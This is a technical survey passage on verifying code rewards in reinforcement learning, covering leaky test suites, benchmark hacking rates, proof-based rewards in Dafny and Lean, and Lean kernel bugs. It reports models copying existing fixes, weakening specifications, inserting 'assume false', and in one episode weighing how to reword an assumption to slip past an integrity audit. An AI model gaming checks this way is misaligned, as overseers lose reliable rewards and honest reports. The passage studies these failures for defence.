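Training tasks taken from real projects often have such gaps, because the original programmers knew things that the task description omits. *The Verification Horizon* reports a task described only as "do-while loop", though its tests also require two features not mentioned in the description. Another task is to fix a loading error, but its tests check unrelated physics calculations, so a program that still has the error can pass. Rajan found two similar cases in NVIDIA's data, where a patch that ignored the reported problem earned the full reward.

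The Qwen Team built an AI judge to filter out such tasks. On human-labelled tasks, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 91 out of 100 for recognising clear instructions and 81 for recognising tests that match them. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. Bad tasks were unusually common among those a model never solved, so a low success rate does not always mean that a task is hard.

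No filter can supply a requirement that only the user knows. The Qwen Team also used a model to classify professional engineers' complaints to a coding assistant. Faulty execution accounted for 56.6% of them and misunderstood requests for 21.1%. An oracle for the written specification could help with the first group, but a program that meets the written request can still draw a complaint of the second kind.

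### Causes and remedies

| Failure | Cause | Would a correctness oracle prevent it? | Is Rice's theorem involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong program passes | The tests omit the inputs on which it fails | Yes | Only in ruling out a perfect replacement for tests |
| The checker counts printed text as a result | A bug in the checker | Yes | No |
| The policy alters the tests | The policy has access to them | Yes, if the policy cannot alter the oracle | No |
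| The policy copies an existing fix | The fix is within reach | No, because the copy may be correct | No |
| The program does what the specification says but not what the user wants | A missing requirement | No | No |

### Must verifiers keep changing as models improve?

*The Verification Horizon* argues that developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers because no fixed reward stays effective as policies become more capable. Rice's theorem does not support this claim, as explained earlier, but the claim could still be true of what happens in training.

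Some of the best evidence comes from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), which looked for deliberate hacking in attempts that had passed SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs. Among the tasks each model passed, the share with at least one successful attempt that involved hacking was 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 73% for the later Fable 5. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6-Sol. The benchmark stayed the same, but newer models exploited its weaknesses far more, especially correct fixes left in the projects' histories.

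Repairs can also fail, which is a reason for continual updating. Luo and colleagues describe a patch that blocked the recorded route to a hidden solution but left the same information reachable by another route. They therefore let agents attempt each repaired task again and examined the new passes. In the Qwen Team's training run without a monitor, the tests still accepted many programs late in training, but the share of clean passes fell sharply.

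Yao and colleagues add that tests written before anyone has seen the programs catch few of the errors. An existing method of this kind found 9.9% of the wrong programs in their audit, while a scaled-down version of their own method, which first examines a sample of the programs, found 72.4%. However, measuring both methods against their own full audit gives theirs an advantage. The full audit also confirmed errors in only about half of the programs that either method rejected.

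But the rise in hacking has not continued. On the same benchmark, Luo and colleagues found hacking on 11% of the tasks that Fable 5.1 passed and on none of the 96 that GPT-6 Astra passed. Part of the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from tasks that Fable 5.1 no longer passed. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 did pass, Fable 5's hacking rate had been 67%, so most of the fall came from less hacking on the same tasks. The agents' access to project histories and the internet differed across models, which makes both the rise and the fall harder to interpret.

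Capability had the opposite effect in *SpecBench*, a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks. Agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Every model did well on the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. Task size had a clearer effect, with the 90th-percentile gap growing by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, although an agent that honestly tried and failed to make the features work together would also produce one.

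A low rate of hacking in new models does not show that a fixed reward would have trained them well. Their developers may have used other rewards and monitors, possibly updated often, to teach them not to hack. The Qwen Team's experiment does not settle the matter either, because it compares an updated monitor with no monitor. A third run with a fixed monitor would have shown how much the updating contributed.

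Taken literally, the thesis is false, because a sound verifier, such as the exhaustive check of 32-bit inputs described earlier, has no false accepts for even the strongest policy to find. A policy stops learning from such a verifier once it solves every task, but harder tasks fix that without a change of verifier. The thesis would be more defensible if it covered only rewards with errors that a policy can learn to exploit, which include most test suites.

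To test that version, researchers could train models of increasing ability against one frozen verifier and independently check a sample of the rewarded programs. The thesis would gain support if the share of wrong programs rose with ability, and rose less when developers kept updating the verifier. A level or falling share would count against the thesis for that kind of reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* comes closest to this design and found no growth in wrong rewarded programs even when training continued for twice as long, but its models were all small.

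## Do rewards based on machine-checked proofs hold up in training?

So far, rewards based on machine-checked proofs have held up well when the policy could not change what it had to prove. In two studies, training on these rewards made models much better at writing verified programs. The known failures come from weak specifications and from loopholes and bugs in particular checkers.

### The specification, the program and the annotations

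A proof-based code reward gives the policy a specification that it may not change. The policy writes a program to meet it, along with annotations that help the verifier complete a proof. This Dafny program finds the largest number in an array:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
    requires a.Length > 0
    ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
    ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
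{
    m := a[0];
    var i := 1;
    while i < a.Length
        invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
        invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
        invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
    {
        if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
        i := i + 1;
    }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. If the array is not empty, no item may be larger than the result m, and m must be one of the items. The `invariant` lines are the annotations, which apply the same two conditions to the items the loop has examined so far.

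The verifier checks the invariants as in the earlier doubling example. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the array, so the invariants cover every item and the specification follows. The verifier also confirms that the program never reads outside the array and that the loop ends. Each fact it has to establish is called a proof obligation.

Dafny translates the obligations into logic and passes them to an automatic solver, and Verus does the same for Rust programs. In Lean, the policy itself has to supply a proof or commands that build one, and a small program called the kernel then checks every step.

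A correct program can still fail verification. Without its last invariant, `Largest` would still return the right number for every array, but Dafny would reject it because the remaining invariants would not establish that `m` comes from the array.

### Training only on accepted programs

*Propose, Solve, Verify* trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write verified Rust programs. One part of the system, the solver, writes programs, while another, the proposer, invents new specifications for practice. Each round of training has four steps:

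1. The solver writes several programs for each specification, and Verus accepts or rejects them.
2. The training algorithm goes back to the original model and trains it to imitate the accepted programs, using at most one per specification.
3. The system labels each specification as easy, medium, hard or impossible, based on the share of the solver's programs that Verus accepted.
4. The proposer sees some labelled examples and writes new specifications of a requested difficulty.

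On Dafny2Verus, a set of 274 problems, the new method solved 65.6% on the first attempt. AlphaVerus, an earlier method that shows a model worked examples without training it, solved 24.1%. Training on accepted programs without new specifications reached 34.5%, so the proposer's new specifications accounted for much of the gain.

The model never saw a human-written solution, but it practised on the specifications of the same 274 problems, so the 65.6% doesn't measure performance on new problems. After training on Dafny2Verus, the model solved 25.3% of the problems in one other set and 16.2% in another, compared with 6.5% and 7.2% for AlphaVerus.

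The paper trains only on accepted programs because Verus is sound but incomplete. Verus can reject correct programs, and GRPO could push the policy away from them. Imitating accepted programs avoids this direct push, but it can still make the rejected programs less likely, because raising the total probability of accepted programs leaves less for all the others. The paper leaves a comparison with algorithms such as GRPO to future work, so we don't know how much the choice helped.

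A proposer could also invent specifications that are very easy to satisfy. The system removes duplicate and malformed specifications, but a well-formed one can still be trivial. However, easy practice problems could not inflate the results directly, because the test problems came with their own specifications.

### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* trains a policy with GRPO, giving it up to 20 turns per task to run the verifier, read the error messages and revise its program. The paper also rewards incomplete proofs, scoring each attempt by the share of proof obligations the verifier could establish, because a pass-or-fail reward gives the policy nothing to learn from when every attempt fails.

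The obligations fall into five categories. Before the policy starts, the system counts how many obligations of each category c the task requires, N_c. If the verifier reports e_c failures in that category, the obligation ratio is:

> Ω = sum of w_c × (N_c − e_c) / N_c, divided by the sum of w_c

Both sums run over the categories the task uses, and a negative fraction counts as 0. When the policy writes a whole program, the weight w_c is 1 for conditions the result must meet (the `ensures` lines), 0.5 for preconditions and safety checks such as array bounds, and 0.25 for loop invariants and termination.

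Suppose a task uses all five categories and has eight `ensures` lines, and an attempt satisfies everything except one of those lines. The fraction for that category is 7/8, so Ω = (0.875 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 2.5 = 0.95.

The final score adds a bonus of 2 for a complete proof and subtracts penalties for cheating, which a separate integrity audit detects. If the audit finds cheating, the program gets no bonus, even if the verifier accepts it.

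| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

The next table shows the share of unseen DafnyBench tasks that a 35-billion-parameter model completed after different kinds of training. DafnyBench is a collection of human-written Dafny programs. In code generation, the model writes the program and its annotations, while in annotation repair it adds the missing annotations to a correct program.

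| Training | Code generation | Annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Partial credit | 93.5% | 76.7% |

Partial credit made a large difference to code generation but almost none to annotation repair. In code generation, the model trained with partial credit solved 28 more of the 124 tasks than the one trained with the pass-or-fail reward. The paper reports whichever version of each model did best on the unseen tasks, so all the trained results are somewhat optimistic, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The training also helped with Rust programs in Verus, which the model had not practised, raising success from 17.2% to 36.6%.

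On SWE-Proof, which is based on repairs to real Python projects, the code generation score rose from 56.3% to 100%. The paper reports 109 test tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 109 comes to 56.3%. Because 18 out of 32 does, the result may come from a smaller sample.

A SWE-Proof proof is also limited to a small Python program that models the required behaviour, and doesn't cover the project itself. In a further experiment, the agent also had to repair the project, and hidden tests checked the repair. After training, 88.1% of the attempts included a complete proof, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the tests, up from 59.6% before training.

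### What partial credit gives up

Partial credit gives up strict soundness, because a wrong program can earn a positive score. The unproved line in the example above could be the most important one, and the program could violate it on every input. Suppose policy A writes a fully proved program 30% of the time, for a score of 3, and otherwise scores 0, so its average is 0.9. Policy B always writes a wrong program that scores 0.95. Moving from A to B raises the measured reward but lowers the true reward from at least 0.3 to 0.

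The gap between complete and incomplete proofs limits this damage. If a share p of a policy's attempts are fully proved, its average score is at most 3p + 1 × (1 − p), which equals 1 + 2p. So:

> p ≥ (average score − 1) / 2

An average of 2.6 therefore guarantees that at least 80% of attempts are fully proved, while an average below 1 doesn't guarantee that any are. A policy can reach the maximum average of 3 only by completing every proof. The risk is greatest early in training, when most attempts fail and partial credit provides most of the signal.

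The paper also tries to prevent the policy from getting credit for easy obligations. Because the system fixes the counts in advance, the policy gains nothing by adding a trivial invariant such as `true`. The weights also matter, because with equal weights, a program with trivial invariants and no proof about its result scored about as well as one with a proof of its result for a simple case.

For annotation repair, the reward also checks whether the policy's annotations establish the intermediate facts in a reference proof. Inserting each fact into the loop as an extra invariant is a flawed test of this. A verifier may assume a loop's invariants while checking that an iteration preserves them, so the inserted fact can be used in its own proof. Programs with empty annotations passed most of these tests. When the experimenters inserted each fact as a separate claim instead, the pass rate for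 such programs fell to about a third of its earlier level.

### How many correct programs get a proof?

A proof-based reward is useful only if the policy can prove enough of its correct programs. Researchers seldom know how many programs are correct, so they can rarely calculate coverage, the share of correct programs that the policy proves. But a sound verifier accepts only correct programs, so coverage is at least the share of all programs that the verifier accepts.

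In early 2026, that share was low in Lean. Amrollahi and colleagues asked two leading models to write programs for Verina and VeriBench, two sets of small Lean tasks. The models then had up to 50 attempts to prove each program correct and, if those failed, another 50 to prove it wrong.

| Result | Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
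| Proved correct | 15% | 19% | 1% | 1% |
| Passed the tests but undecided | 60% | 53% | 39% | 28% |
| Failed the tests | 5% | 4% | 40% | 34% |
| Did not get as far as the tests | 20% | 24% | 21% | 37% |

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 142 Verina programs that passed the tests and proved 29 of them correct. That is about 20% of the correct programs if all 142 were correct, and a larger share if some were wrong. The models did not prove any program wrong. Undecidability probably does not explain the missing proofs, since every task came with a reference program that somebody had already proved correct. The models ran out of attempts, and each reply was limited to 4,096 tokens.

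Later results are much better, though none comes from the same test. The system in Tan's *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) splits a Lean proof into smaller parts, and it solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved Verina tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 97.6% of the unseen DafnyBench code-generation tasks in the environment built for *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, so coverage on those tasks was at least 97.6% if Dafny's verdicts were right.

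Dafny's solver does much of the routine reasoning that a Lean proof has to spell out. The Dafny agents could also rewrite a program that was hard to verify, whereas Amrollahi and colleagues did not let the program change once the search for a proof began. By the autumn, models could write far longer Lean proofs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is over 13 million lines long. The 15% figure is therefore out of date as a measure of what models can prove, although a training run cannot spend as much effort on every program as that proof took.

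The Dafny experiments also directly measured false rejects. During code generation, a second model, trained only to repair annotations, replaced the annotations in each submission and almost never changed the program. In 165 of 1,589 test episodes, the verifier rejected the original submission but accepted the version with new annotations, which raised the success rate from 61.9% to 72.3%. So without this help, the verifier accepted at most 61.9 / 72.3, or about 86%, of the correct programs. The reported 93.5% includes the second model's help, and training without it reached 88.7%.

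Partial credit did not help when a policy was too weak to finish any proofs. On SWE-Proof annotation repair, no model with 14 billion parameters or fewer got above 3.4%, and they all ended training at 0%. The 35-billion-parameter model also began near zero, at 3.1%, but reached 68.8%.

### Weak and altered specifications

If nothing stopped it, a policy could delete the second `ensures` line of `Largest` and return a number bigger than every item. It could instead add a requirement that the array contain exactly one item, and return that item. It could also leave the specification alone and write `assume false` in the program. The verifier would then accept anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

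The integrity audit checks for both kinds of cheating. It extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, clause by clause. It also searches for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. The failure rate fell in every run, and for the largest model it ended near zero.

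In one episode, the model worked out that the specification was impossible to meet and inserted an assumption to fill the gap. The verifier accepted the program, but the audit applied the heavy penalty. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

The search for forbidden commands is weak because it depends on a list that may be incomplete. The comparison of specifications is more secure because it accepts only a match with the original. The low final rate of cheating also includes only the cheating that the audit can recognise.

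Freezing the specification does not help if it was weak from the start. Tan trained a model on Dafny versions of programming-contest problems, and its average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. This average includes partial credit for programs that compile, so it is not a success rate. Tan examined the model's answers to five of the tasks. In one task, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned 0.

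In another case, the specification included a function that already calculated the required area, and the model called it. Tan counts both cases as specification hacking, but only the first program is wrong. The second always returns the right answer, though it is a poor training example because the model did not have to work out the calculation.

Tan next used a language model to filter a larger collection, which left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. Training on these was much less successful. The average reward on unseen tasks reached 0.247 and then fell to 0.097, partly because the filter had also removed easy tasks. A larger model that could make four attempts, with the verifier's messages in between, went from solving 5.4% of the unseen tasks to 31.1%. (The thesis's abstract gives the starting point as 9.7%, but that is the final score of the earlier, smaller model.)

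### A missing proof that Lean did not report

On April 30, 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a new model for writing Lean proofs from the Chinese company DeepSeek, appeared to set a record on a benchmark of competition mathematics. Within a day, Lean users noticed that some of its published proofs contained almost no mathematics. They traced the cause in a discussion archived in Zulip Chat Archive's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025).

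The proofs used a command that searches for a theorem to complete the current step. When the search fails, the command inserts a placeholder for the missing proof, and Lean normally warns the user. In the version DeepSeek used, a particular combination of commands suppressed the warning, and Lean never passed the theorem to its kernel. The fault was in Lean's front end, the part that processes what users write, and newer versions had already fixed it.

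Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, lists at least three affected proofs and describes the trick as something the model had learned. That is plausible, because a false proof that passed the check would have earned the same reward as a real one, and the smaller version of the model often used part of the trick. But the evidence comes from the finished proofs, not training records. The effect on the published results was probably small, as Rute expected the score on one benchmark to fall by less than a percentage point.

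An audit of axioms would have exposed the false proofs. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem relies on, and an ordinary proof should use only three standard ones. Run on these theorems, the command would have reported that they did not exist. Rechecking Lean's output with a separate program would not have been enough, because Lean had left the false theorems out of the output. A code reward therefore needs to confirm both that Lean reports no errors and that the required theorem is present.

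Another participant in the discussion, GasStationManager, advised laboratories to use the safest available proof checking during training, even if it is slower. Finding such an error after training may mean that a lot of computing time was wasted.

More recently, in September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed Lean marking a very short, invalid proof of the theorem as checked. The cause was a bug in how Lean extracts part of a piece of text, and the kernel was again not at fault.

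### False proofs that passed Lean's kernel

Bugs in the kernel are more serious. If the kernel accepts one proof of a contradiction, it will accept a proof of any statement, so a policy that learned to exploit the bug could earn the full reward on every task.

Lean's developers fixed several such bugs in July and August 2026. The official release notes *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, and an attacker who could do that already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

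On July 25, three days after that fix, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean accepted the proof, but it was invalid. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel discarded part of a definition before checking it for certain complicated data types, so it could miss an invalid expression in that part. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), this bug could be exploited even through comparator.

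Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes further fixes in August. One bug involved the kernel's test of whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it misses some equal pairs. To save time, the kernel had been combining earlier results. If it had found that A equals B and B equals C, it accepted that A equals C, even if a direct test would have failed. Its results therefore depended on the order of the tests, and OpenAI's models exploited this to prove a contradiction. The kernel now stores each result separately.

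None of these bugs follows from Rice's theorem. Checking a finished proof is decidable, so a checker without such errors is possible, and programmers could fix each one. De Moura also describes the Collatz bug as an error in Lean's implementation, not its underlying logic.

An ordinary proof would be unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug by accident. Exploiting it required metaprogramming, in which a user's code constructs definitions and sends them straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming in Lean, but de Moura rejects this because attackers have other ways to reach the kernel, and the kernel should reject bad definitions without help. Designers of a code reward could still ban metaprogramming in submissions as an extra precaution, though this would be one more list of forbidden commands that might have gaps.

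### Independent checkers and their limits

Checking each proof again with a program that other people wrote can also fail. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture also passed a week-old version of nanoda, Lean's main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

The two checkers had unrelated bugs. Nanoda examined the part that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it failed to verify a name inside the invalid expression, and the proof exploited both errors. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date version would have rejected the proof. De Moura reports that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

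Checkers can also share weaknesses. In August, nanoda accepted a false proof that exploited another newly found bug in Lean's kernel. A third checker, lean4lean, probably did not have that bug, but it had the Collatz bug because its developer had copied the relevant part of the official kernel.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. Writing two days after the Collatz fix, he knew of no case where one had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. He compares them to a spare car that people tow everywhere and that also won't start when needed.

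Evidence from the following weeks favours the checkers. De Moura reported on August 1 that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Nanoda also rejected both false proofs that exploited the equality bug. These were deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often a second checker would help in ordinary use, but they are a good model of a policy under strong pressure to find an exploit.

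Since October 2026, Lean has included four additional checkers and a command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The proof has to assume that a form of set theory is consistent, as expected from Gödel's second theorem. De Moura adds that bugs could remain in the software that compiles and runs con-leche. The developers therefore produced a Rust version too, which is unlikely to have the same bugs.

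Speed should not be an obstacle for short programs. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematical library, which is 2.5 million lines long, in about 100 seconds. De Moura says the current method can't handle the largest projects, some of which exceed 50 million lines. Dafny and Verus have no direct equivalent of con-leche, because they normally rely on their solver's result and do not produce a full proof that another program could check. Both training studies depended on verifiers of this kind.

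Adding more checkers doesn't help when the formal statement doesn't express the intended claim. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis used a subtraction where the conjecture needs an equation, which made the pair 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. The statement is true as written, so all six checks in comparator's online version correctly accepted the proof. Of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested, the pair actually adds up to only one, 6.

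People still have to read the statement being proved, as with the proofs about open-source libraries. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises running extra tests on AI-generated Lean code before trusting it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November, nobody had run those tests on that code systematically.
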